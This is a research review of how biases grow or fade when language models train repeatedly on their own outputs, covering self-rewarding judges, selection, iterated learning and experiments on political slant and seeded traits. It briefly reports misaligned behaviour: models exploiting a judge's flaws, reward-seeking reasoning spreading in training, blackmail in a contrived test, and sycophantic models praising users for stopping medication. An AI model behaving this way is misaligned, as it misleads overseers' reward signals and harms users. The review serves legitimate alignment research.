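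Part of this growth would occur even with a fair judge. Suppose all 11 versions of a translation are equally good and the judge's scores contain only random errors. The version with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error, which averages 1.59 standard deviations for 11 normally distributed errors. Errors with a standard deviation of 4 points would thus create an apparent bias of 6.3 points, about as much as GPT-4's bias increased. They would not explain the 8.1 points of bias present at the start, before any selection.

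The model's parameters did not change between the first step and the tenth, so the experiment is evidence about which answers a model selects when it judges its own work. It can't show that training makes a model a more biased judge, but it does show why a rise in the scores a model gives itself is poor evidence of progress.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model's judgements of its own answers to train it. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Later rounds followed the loop already described, in which DPO trains the model on its own best- and worst-scoring answers. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged the scores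 and discarded pairs that tied. Each round continued from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference model.

GPT-4, as an outside judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time after initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-reward and 20.4% after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

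A model's preference for its own answers over other models' answers matters less here than one might expect. All four answers come from the same model, so a judge that added a point to every answer would still choose the same best and worst. Inflated scores do harm mainly near the top of the scale, where more answers tie at 5 and drop out. The judge's preferences among its own answers shape the next model.

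A preference for long answers is the best-documented bias in models that judge their own answers. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that, because of this preference, choosing preference pairs by score alone makes answers longer with each round of training. For each pair, they therefore chose the shortest of the answers that scored at or near the top and rejected the longest of those that scored at or near the bottom.

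Their method also trains the model to judge better. The model writes 11 judgements of each answer, then follows a third set of instructions to act as a "meta-judge" that compares pairs of judgements. The preferred judgements become training data for judging. The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and use length control. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length, and lengths are in characters.

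| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: length | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Meta-rewarding: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Length control kept the answers within about 6% of their starting length. Ordinary self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, as Wu and colleagues had predicted for a judge that receives no training. They also warned that such a model might start to exploit its judge's flaws, but these win rates levelled off rather than collapsing.

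The meta-judge was also biased. It preferred longer judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgement was too long. It could also favour whichever judgement came first or second, so they showed it every pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins in the favoured position. If the first position won 60% of the time, a win there counted 0.4 and a win in the second position 0.6. These corrections handle biases that the researchers already knew about. They would not remove a bias that the judge and meta-judge share and that nobody has thought to measure.

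### When the reward is the model's own confidence

The effect of a prompted judge is hard to calculate, but a simple case isolates the feedback. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. The model then gives higher rewards to answers it was already likely to write. Real judges may behave similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that link self-preference to perplexity, with judges favouring text that they find easy to predict.

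With the current model π_t as the reference model, the ideal policy for the next round is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(log π_t(y) / β) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. They become 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6 to 1 in successive rounds, so the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96%, although no round adds new information. With β = 0.1, the share reaches 98.9% in a single round, while with β = 10 it takes about 22 rounds to reach 96%.

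Whether a bias grows depends on how common it is at the start. With two possible answers, a biased one that starts at 60% takes over, one that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16% and then 4% in successive rounds, and an exact 50:50 split doesn't change. However, this rule applies to individual answers, and the same trait can appear in many different answers. Suppose 40% of a model's output is one biased stock phrase, and the rest is six unbiased answers at 10% each. Squaring raises the biased share to 73% in one round and 98% in two, even though it started as a minority. A bias that is always worded the same way therefore has an advantage over unbiased answers that vary.

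The growth also depends on the reference model. If the penalty compares every round with the original model and β is still 1, the 60% share rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over three rounds, because the log-odds grow by a constant amount each round instead of doubling. The example gets the effect of length wrong. Its reward favours short answers, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability, whereas Wu and colleagues' prompted judge favoured long ones.

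### A guarantee about confidence

The same calculation underlies a more optimistic result. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, use the log-probability reward and the moving reference model, and prove that repeated rounds can rescue a model that starts badly. Their measure of a bad start is

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer).

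A model that is certain of every answer has κ = 1, and one that gives its favourite answer a probability of 1% has κ = 100. In this theory, a model fails on a prompt if it gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. Fu and colleagues show that after a single round of training on n samples, the worst-case failure rate is at least of the order of √(κ × log|Π| / n), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of models that training could select. With repeated rounds, the influence of the initial κ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

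The guarantee requires that training can reach the ideal policy. The model's favourite answer must also keep a probability above a fixed minimum, and a fixed lead over the runner-up, on every prompt and in every round. These conditions are most plausible for short answers. If a model gives its preferred next word fragment a probability of 90% at every step, a 200-fragment answer made of those choices has a probability of less than one in a billion, which makes κ larger than a billion.

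The guarantee doesn't cover bias or quality as an outsider would judge it. Suppose a model gives a false answer 40% of the time and three other answers, one of them true, 20% each. With β = 1, the false answer's share rises to 57% after one round and 84% after two. By the theory's definition, the model has gone from failure to success. The 60/40 example counts as a success from the start, and still does when the larger share reaches 96%.

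Greater confidence helps when the most likely answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The mathematics that predicts this improvement also predicts that bias will grow when the most likely answer is biased.

### Remedies

Some remedies check whether the judgements are stable. CREAM, a method from 2025, adds a regularisation term that makes the rewards more consistent from round to round, which Fu and colleagues say yields more robust preference data. This should help against noisy judgements that change from one version of the model to the next, but it is less promising against a stable bias. In the 60/40 example, every version ranks the two answers in the same order, so a consistency check would not detect the bias.

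DICE instead corrects a known bias and brings back outside data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a model that has already been through DPO. As the formula behind DPO implies, the change that training made to an answer's probability can serve as a reward:

r(y) = β × log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − α × (length of y).

The first term rewards answers that the previous round made more likely. On its own, it would repeat that round's effect. If DPO raised the share of long answers from 20% to 40%, fitting the same reward a second time would raise it to 64%, and a third time to 83%. Any skew in the original labels would keep pushing the model in the same direction, even with no new labels.

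The second term controls length. Without it, the chosen answers in the first self-generated dataset were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the original preference data had almost no length gap. The researchers searched for the penalty α that would bring the average difference closest to zero, and α = 0.023 reduced it to −21 characters. Length can still affect which answer is chosen for a given prompt when the average difference is zero, and zero would be the wrong target if users needed longer answers.

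DICE also mixes in pairs from the original preference data, so that the model doesn't depend entirely on its own judgements. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe these as human preferences, but the experiments used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Reusing these pairs keeps the model close to the original labeller's preferences, including any bias in them. With both measures, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 8.0 points for a model based on Mistral and by 9.4 for one based on Llama 3.

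Developers can also change how the judge reaches its verdict. Yang and colleagues had their most biased judges compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one criterion at a time, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to reason before deciding gave less consistent results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit varied between models, and some Qwen judges became more biased.

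## Why repeated self-training might amplify, preserve or reduce a bias

A model that rewards its own most likely answers strengthens whatever it already favours, as the 60/40 example showed. Most repeated training is less extreme, and filtering, fresh labels and older data can each affect a bias differently. Researchers' four main arguments about how repeated training changes a bias reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about how a model learns and who chooses its data.

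### Copying the proportions in the data

The simplest assumption is that a trained model reproduces the proportions in its data, as it would after ideal SFT. Under this assumption, if developers train each model on a random sample of the previous model's answers, the expected share of long answers stays constant.

Any single run will still drift. With 1,000 answers per round and a starting share of 20%, the share after ten rounds has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Rare kinds of answer are the most likely to disappear. One that the model gives once in a thousand times has a 37% chance of being absent from a round's sample, and a model that copied the sample exactly would never give it again.

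Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, work out when a model copies its training data accurately enough to keep a bias stable. They consider developers who repeatedly retrain a model on a growing collection of internet data, to which both people and the current model add examples in each round. Suppose the collection contains photos of female health workers that could equally well show a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the labels say "nurse". If the model samples its labels in the same proportions, it will also write "nurse" two thirds of the time. But if it always gives the most likely label, it will write "nurse" every time, and the share of "nurse" labels in the collection will climb from 67% towards 83% when people and the model add equal numbers of labels.

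The condition for stability is that the bias in a model's outputs never differs from the bias in its training data by more than some δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then stays within

(m + k)/m × δ

of the bias in the original human data, however many rounds follow. With δ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if half of the new data come from people and 20 points if a tenth do. Even without new human data, the old examples slow the growth. If each round adds as many model-labelled examples as the collection held at the start, their more detailed bound is about 6 points after ten rounds. Errors of 2 points could add up to 22 points if each model trained only on its predecessor's outputs.

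These are upper limits, and they apply only if the questions people ask stay the same. In the experiments, toxicity and repetition in generated text grew over the rounds, but they grew far less when the model sampled its text than when it used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation.

Many pipelines fall between sampling and always taking the top answer. A common setting, temperature 0.8, raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales. If the choice between two answers depends on a single word, an answer with a 60% share rises to 62% after one round and 98% after ten. Each round has the same effect as rewarding the model for its own likely answers with β = 4, even though the pipeline has no explicit reward.

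Copying can also fail because a model learns traits from its data that nobody counted. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering examples of an unwanted trait out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. They traced two odd behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. How often a trait visibly appears in the data can therefore be a poor guide to how often the next model will show it.

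### A pull towards what the learner expects

Suppose instead that each new model interprets its data in light of its own expectations. Cognitive scientists study this process in people as iterated learning, in which each learner learns from examples that the previous learner produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners eventually converges to the learners' prior (the probabilities they gave each belief before seeing any examples), regardless of the examples at the start of the chain.

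Suppose each learner in a chain chooses between two beliefs about a writing community: that 70% of its answers are long, or that 30% are. The learners' prior gives the first belief a probability of 80%. Each learner reads ten answers by its predecessor, adopts one of the beliefs with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it, and writes ten answers for the next learner. If the chain starts with a teacher who holds the second belief, the chance that a learner holds the first is 25% after one round, 54% after three and 78% after ten, and it approaches 80% with further rounds. If learners read only one answer each, the chance is 71% after a single round. Reading more answers per round slows the approach to 80% but doesn't change the limit.

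The distribution of beliefs stops changing once it matches the prior. At that point, a learner's belief and the answers it writes have the joint distribution that its successor assumes when applying Bayes' rule. A successor that infers a belief from those answers will therefore also hold beliefs in the proportions of the prior.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models. They assume that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. In each round, the model learns from the previous round's examples, a task or some other feedback rules out certain beliefs, and the model generates new examples from the most probable belief that remains. They derive that the chain settles on whichever permitted belief had the highest prior probability.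 A permitted belief that starts only slightly more probable than its rivals would therefore end up with all the probability.

That conclusion applies to an idealised chain. In the ten-answer example, learners who always adopt the more probable belief keep switching between the two beliefs, because a sample of ten is sometimes misleading, and they hold the long-answer belief 76% of the time. Ren and colleagues tested the predictions on a causal-reasoning puzzle with 243 possible rules and on a game in which models suggested words for an acronym. The models favoured short, common words, and the researchers could redirect this bias by changing which answers the feedback allowed. Training that changed the model's parameters, such as DPO, amplified the bias more than examples in a prompt did.

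The theory applies only if every learner starts from the same prior, as in restarted training. In continued training, each model's updated beliefs become the next model's prior, so the pull towards the original prior disappears. The prediction is then the same as for copying, because a Bayesian learner that treats its own outputs as new evidence will not change its beliefs on average, although chance will push it towards certainty in one of them.

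The largest test on ordinary text is *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), in which Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama 2 and Mistral models over ten generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned the original model on 50,000 passages written by the latest model. They repeated each condition with five random seeds. The share of English verb forms in a test set that were regular rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The least common quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

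The starting text seemed to matter little, as the theory predicts. On a scale of how systematically sentence form reflects meaning, Llama runs that began with natural text started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31, while runs that began with artificially regular text started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. But both first rose for about three generations, which a steady pull towards the prior doesn't explain. Filtering out a random 30% of passages changed little, but keeping the 70% that another model scored highest for communicating their content left the final score at 0.48.

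This is good evidence that restarted self-training can move text in a consistent direction, but it concerns grammar rather than social or political bias. The cause is also less certain than the direction. The researchers normally generated text at temperature 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each step, which alone would remove rare forms. If the prior were simply the original model's usual behaviour, the chain should have stayed about as regular as human text, which that model had learned to imitate. The relevant prior may instead be a tendency that appears only in how the model learns and generates. In that case, nobody could use the original model's answers to predict where a political bias would end up.

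### Keeping the preferred answers

Self-training usually involves a choice about which outputs to keep. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use the example of image generators that offer a user four pictures. The user picks one to enlarge, the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. This training uses no reward and none of the rejected pictures, but the users' selection has much the same effect as a reward.

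In their mathematical model, the user chooses among K outputs with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the reward that describes the user's taste. When K is very large, training on the chosen outputs gives

p_(t+1)(y) = p_t(y) × e^(r(y)) / Z.

One round therefore gives the ideal policy with β = 1, and t rounds from the same starting model are equivalent to one round with β = 1/t. Ten mild rounds are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, which is strong enough to turn a 70:30 split among raters into near unanimity. A smaller K weakens the effect. If 10% of outputs have a trait worth one point of reward, one round raises the share to 23% when K is very large and to 18% when K is four.

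In log-odds, each round adds the same amount. The table shows a trait that starts at 10% and gains 1 in log-odds per round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Restarted training, same push each round | 10% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

The restarted row applies when each round shifts the original model by the same amount. DPO and reinforcement learning do this if the original model is the reference and the labels favour the trait by a constant margin. SFT on selected answers can work differently. If it runs until the model matches its data, the trait would follow the upper row despite the restarts, because the latest model's answers already contain the effect of every earlier selection. If fine-tuning covered only 80% of the distance in log-odds from the original model to the selected data, the trait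 would rise and level off at 86%.

Mixing in human data limits the effect of selection in a similar way, but does not remove the bias. Suppose 10% of human examples have the trait, and each round mixes them with selected outputs from the latest model. With the same reward as before and a very large K, the trait levels off at 12% if nine tenths of the data are human, at 34% if half are, and at 86% if a tenth are. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in the original data keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data, but also that the average of e^r stays above its starting value.

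Experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, fit this account. Ferbach and colleagues kept the images that a classifier was most confident about, and that rule alone produced biases. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on preferred images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. Mixing in real images brought the proportions of the classes back towards the original, but a small share of real images was not enough when someone deliberately selected misleading images.

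### Selection within a training run

Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection many times within one round. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability π of an answer changes at each update. Simplified, it is

change in π = (learning rate) × π × (advantage) + noise,

where the advantage also includes help from updates on similar answers. Biologists use equations of this form for competing types in a population. Leaving out the noise, the log-odds between two answers change by the learning rate times the difference in their advantages, so a constant difference produces the upper row of the table in small steps.

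Finding out where a trait's advantage comes from is harder. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that expresses training pressures as measurable quantities, and test it on several training pipelines and models. They want to replace arguments about which pressures matter with measurements, so that developers can address the pressure that spreads a trait instead of its symptoms.

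*Physics of RL*, a toy model of the same question, illustrates why a habit that earns a higher reward may still not spread. Its main example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to score well. If answers with this reasoning earn more at first but are very rare, the model may get better at the task without the reasoning, which removes its advantage before it has spread. Training on varied tasks can change the outcome. If the habit transfers between tasks and the task-specific skills do not, every new kind of task strengthens the habit. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to take over.

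The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and wants experiments to test them. If the reasoning holds for biases, flattery that raises a grader's scores on every subject should spread more easily than a slant that raises them on only one.

### Labels that respond to the model

The calculations so far keep the reward constant, but people often like a trait only up to a point. Once the trait passes that point, fresh labels can push against it, much as Meta's developers reduced emoji use by changing their annotation guidelines and data. Suppose the labels again add 1 to the log-odds when a trait is at 10%, but this push shrinks steadily as the trait spreads, reaches zero at 50% and turns negative above that. Under continued training, the trait goes from 10% to 23%, 37%, 45%, 48% and 49%, and settles at 50%.

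Strong optimisation can spoil this correction. If every push is ten times as large, the trait jumps to almost 100% in the first round, drops to 1% in the second and jumps back in the third, because each round overshoots even though the labels point in the right direction. The correction also depends on raters being able to notice the excess. Someone who compares two answers can see that one has too many emojis, but not that the model has taken the same side in its last hundred conversations.

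Labels can also lose their grip once nearly every answer has the trait. Ferbach and colleagues show that each round of selection raises the average of e^r by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward available. When all answers earn the same reward, the variance is zero and selection has nothing left to work on. The same happens with preference pairs. If a share p of answers has a trait, 2p(1 − p) of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one answer with it. That is half of all pairs when p is 50%, but only 2% when p is 99%. The trait stops growing, but the labels also contain too few comparisons to bring it down, so under continued training it persists near its maximum. Answers from another model or from people would restore the missing comparisons.

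Correction also depends on raters' standards staying stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' model to users whose tastes change along with the outputs they see. It identifies drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the main risks, and real data as a stabiliser. If users had grown used to flattery, new labels from them would not correct a bias towards it. The standard is even less stable when the model sets its own reward. Zhong (2026) found that 60 such runs from one small model produced noticeably different personalities (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*).

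### Predictions for one model

Suppose an original model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, and developers train it until the rate is 30%. They then begin repeated self-training without human data. The table gives the long-run bias rate for each of the four mechanisms acting alone, using the pushes from the examples above. It assumes that copying is exact, that the learner's prior corresponds to the original 10%, and that under restarted training the pushes from selection and correction apply to the original model.

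| Mechanism | Continued training | Restarted training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 30% on average, with drift | 30% on average, with drift |
| Pull towards the prior | 30% on average, with drift | Falls to 10% |
| Selection for the trait | Rises towards 100% | Falls to 23% |
| Fresh labels that are neutral at 50% | Rises to 50% | Falls to 19% |

Under restarted training, three of the mechanisms would lower the rate from 30%, so a fall is weak evidence for any one of them. Selection would still leave the trait at more than twice its original rate, which is amplification relative to the original rate but decay relative to 30%. A more informative experiment would train on randomly chosen outputs, which removes selection and labels, and would start some runs above the original rate and others below it. Restarted runs should converge from both sides if the prior is responsible, whereas each group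 should stay on average where it began if the models simply copy. Most experiments on bias come closer to testing one of these conditions than to comparing all of them cleanly.

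## What experiments on repeated training have found

Four studies have followed a bias through several rounds of training on model-written text, and their results seem to conflict. In GPT-2, a political bias grew for six rounds. In a study of a newer Llama model, it grew under supervised fine-tuning but not under DPO. Seven personality traits and beliefs that researchers had trained into models mostly persisted or faded, except under continued DPO. In a loop with reinforcement learning, a bias climbed towards 100% in each of the first three rounds and then met increasing resistance.

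### Political news and GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 53.7% of GPT-2's articles leaned right after it was trained on balanced human articles. That share rose to 67.6% in round 6, then stabilised. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so the left-leaning share must have fallen from roughly a tenth of the output to almost nothing.

In each round of this loop, the researchers cut the original human articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and joined the continuations into new articles. They did not select among the articles. To make the results reproducible, they always took the most probable next token. Doing so can exaggerate a majority by itself, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of training on model-written text.

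This way of choosing outputs also makes it harder to interpret the result of a remedy the researchers tried. They trained the model for 25 passes through the data instead of 5 to make it copy the data more closely, because Taori and Hashimoto's theory implies that close copying keeps a bias stable. The extra training slowed the bias's growth in early rounds but not in later ones, and text quality fell further. This failure is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory requires the model's outputs to match the data, and outputs chosen this way may not match even after perfect learning.

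Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that bias amplification is separate from model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on their own output. In one test, they started with only centrist articles and kept 10% of the human articles in every round. Quality held up while the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds, which suggests that bias can change without a loss of quality. However, all the human articles were centrist, so 88.2% was still below the centrist share in the data, and the rise could be ordinary imitation rather than amplification.

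For their second argument, they looked across 66 versions of GPT-2 for neurons (the individual units of the network) whose weights changed in step with the bias or with text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked the bias, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. They interpret this overlap as small, but two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance (3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216). The overlap is consistent with the two problems being unrelated, but it doesn't show that the network handles them in different places. When they repeated the test using the neurons' activity instead of their weights, they found 3,062 neurons for bias and only 2 for quality. At their 5% threshold, about 460 neurons should pass by chance on average, so a count of 2 casts doubt on the test.

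They also ran a simulation without language models. They fitted a model to samples from a distribution with a mean of 0.5, weighting each sample by its probability under an earlier distribution with a mean of 0.6, which stood for biased pretraining. In later rounds, they weighted each model's samples by that model's own probabilities. Over ten rounds, the mean moved towards 0.6 and the distribution narrowed. Without the weights, nothing changed. Weighting a model's samples by its own probabilities squares its distribution, just as rewarding a model for its own likely answers does with β = 1. A bias can therefore grow even when samples are large enough to rule out chance losses. But the weights cause this growth, and the GPT-2 experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning applies such weights.

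### A loop with drifting users

Wang, Cai and colleagues designed their loop to imitate a service that loses the users it serves badly, so the share of prompts from left-leaning articles shrank in every round. By round 3 of continued training, the right-leaning share of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations was 11.6 percentage points higher after training on model-written text than after training on human text. The table gives the results for restarted training and includes the difference under continued training for comparison.

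| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, model-written text | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Restarted, human text | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |
| Difference, restarted | 0 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| Difference, continued | 0 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.116 |

In the first two rounds, the starting point for training made little difference. In round 3, the score for model-written text stopped rising under restarted training, as expected if restarts keep a bias from accumulating. But the control run's score also rose by 4 points in that round, which accounts for most of the fall in the difference between the two runs. With only three rounds and one run per condition, this is modest evidence that restarting limits the bias.

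Unlike the GPT-2 study, this one sampled the training text at the model's own probabilities. The model-written text should have added nothing if the models had copied their data exactly, but it added 6 points in the first round. The evaluation may explain part of this because it used the most probable continuation of each test article, so a small shift in the model's probabilities could change many of the scored articles.

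Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that bias grows faster under continued training when left-leaning users leave, but their tests on Llama-2-7B make that explanation less certain. The score rose from 0.580 to 0.706 when every round used the same prompts. With new prompts, it reached 0.740 when the left-leaning share shrank and 0.746 when the share stayed constant. The new prompts therefore seem to matter more than the shrinking share, although differences of 3 or 4 points could also be chance.

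The starting data also affected the growth. When only 20% of the initial articles leaned left, the Llama-2 model rose from 0.642 to 0.693, a smaller increase than in the other run, which rose from 0.580 to 0.740. The increase was also smaller in log-odds (0.23 compared with 0.72), so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference. Both runs ended near 0.7, which would fit a pull towards a level set by the model itself. A run that started above 0.7 would test this better.

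The second task used questions about knowledge and requests for creative writing. The model's preference for non-creative answers grew as the researchers reduced the share of creative examples from 20% to zero over five rounds. The raw preference scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, but the researchers rescaled them with the lowest and highest values as the endpoints, which makes small changes look large.

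Accuracy in mathematics fell overall. Using more easy school problems and fewer olympiad problems as prompts slowed the decline in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped it up in a model with 7 billion. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to changes in the data, but two models are too few to show that size made the difference.

### Old data and another model's data

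The two studies had different results with accumulation, in which each round trains on all earlier data as well as the newest. In the GPT-2 experiment, it reduced the right-leaning share to 42.7% by round 10, below the original model's 46.8%. In the Llama and Qwen experiments on news, it at best slowed the growth of the bias and never moved the score towards 0.5. On Llama-2-7B, it did not limit the bias under continued training.

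The human data probably explain the difference. Wang, Wu and colleagues kept a balanced set, with a third of the articles each from the left, the right and the centre. Wang, Cai and colleagues kept a set in which 60% of the articles leaned right. Training on old data moves a model towards whatever those data contain, so accumulation can preserve or remove a bias.

Text from another model has a similar effect. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of its own text and text from Llama-3.1-8B. With equal shares, the bias score rose from 0.616 to 0.718 under continued training and to 0.696 under restarted training. With 20% of the text from Qwen itself, the score under continued training went from 0.605 to 0.699 in one round, then slipped to 0.690 and 0.674. (The table's caption defines the percentage in two opposite ways, but the discussion makes clear that 20% is Qwen's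 own share.)

The researchers point out that the bias no longer increased steadily when the share of self-generated text was small. But it still ended 7 points above its starting level, and nearly all of the increase came in the first round. The Llama model did not change between rounds, so four fifths of the text always came from the same source. A model trained on such a mixture should settle near that source's level of bias, whether high or low.

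### DPO on text quality

In a preliminary experiment on the same news task, Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO and chose between answers by text quality alone. With drifting users, the bias score fell from 0.631 to 0.613 under continued training and to 0.625 under restarted training. With repeated prompts and a constant mix, it rose to 0.676 in round 2 and returned to 0.646 in round 3. Text quality improved in all three runs.

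One suggested explanation is that DPO makes biased patterns less preferred, but changes of 1 or 2 points are within the sampling error for 1,000 test articles. A simpler explanation is that the quality of the answers had little to do with their political leaning, so the labels favoured neither side. The result would probably have been different if the better-written answers had also leaned right.

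### Traits that researchers had added

Roe and colleagues tested a broader set of traits. They trained models to give harmful advice or to show a mystical and effusive tone, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares or contempt for humanity. In each round of the main supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiments, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest model's answers to everyday requests for advice.

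Most traits persisted or decayed, and whether a trait grew depended on tiny changes in the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew in a model seeded with 24 examples when each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by round 6. More data per round made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the mystical tone stayed about constant, and some runs kept it for 20 rounds.

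This pattern resembles the one in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, where learners drift towards their prior, more slowly when each sees more examples. The original models rarely showed these traits, so a drift back towards their usual behaviour would make the traits fade. Thirty examples may also be too few to teach a trait reliably.

In the document experiments, models from 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral openings, such as a sentence about a teenager winning a science competition. Only 12 of 270 runs met the researchers' rule for amplification. Five involved the mystical tone, five involved NVIDIA and two involved harmful advice. In the clearest examples, amplification occurred with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of these cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so they were more robust than the SFT cases.

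Hopelessness was the exception among the SFT cases, accounting for 36 of the 43 successful reruns from the same seeded model. But none of its reruns succeeded when the researchers retrained that model.

Continued training alone added little. In the SFT runs on hopelessness, continuing from the previous model changed which runs amplified the trait but not the overall pattern. A continued run on Qwen3-4B using documents produced no amplification, as the copying account predicts.

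When a trait grew under SFT, the text usually deteriorated too. Models that grew more hopeless, for example, ended up repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since nobody would deploy such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception. Models that grew more sycophantic remained fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or running up debt on every credit card, so a check for incoherent text could miss them.

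### When the newest model always wins

The clearest growth came from training Qwen3-4B with DPO. To imitate users who consistently prefer newer models, Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers in each round from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original. Nobody compared the answers, so the labels depended only on which model wrote each one.

Such labels can favour a trait without anyone judging it. If the original model shows the trait in a share p of its answers and the latest model in a share q, then among pairs in which only one answer has the trait,

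share won by the answer with the trait = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)).

The log-odds of this share equal the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p. If p is 10% and q is 15%, the trait wins 61% of those pairs. As q grows, the trait wins more often, so each round of training makes the next round's labels more lopsided.

The experiments gave similar results. With continued training, the mystical tone grew strongly, superstitious optimism grew in most settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely increased. After the first round of DPO, the scores were still close to the original model's, so most of the growth started from a difference too small for the judge to detect. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier, though that model differed less from the latest one.

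When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, which the formula for the ideal policy would not have predicted. At β = 0.4, the highest value tested, the formula predicts that the trait in the example would rise from 15% to 36% and then 97% under continued training, and to 26%, 67% and then 99% under restarted training. Restarted training would reproduce the previous model's rate only at β = 1.

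The likely reason is that each round was too short to approach the ideal policy. The models usually saw 40 to 160 pairs, once each. These small steps add up under continued training, but restarted training takes a similar small step from the same place every time. Experiments with heavier training only partly support this explanation. With 600 pairs per round and a constant learning rate, restarted models showed a slight rise that stopped after the second round. Much higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent text.

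Continued DPO also damaged the text less than SFT did. In most runs that amplified superstitious optimism, the judge's coherence scores stayed high and the branching factor, a measure of variety, rose at first. So the models were expressing the trait in more ways instead of repeating one phrase. But sentences became much shorter by round 4 in the example the researchers examined. In three runs with many pairs and a weak KL penalty, coherence and variety both dropped sharply.

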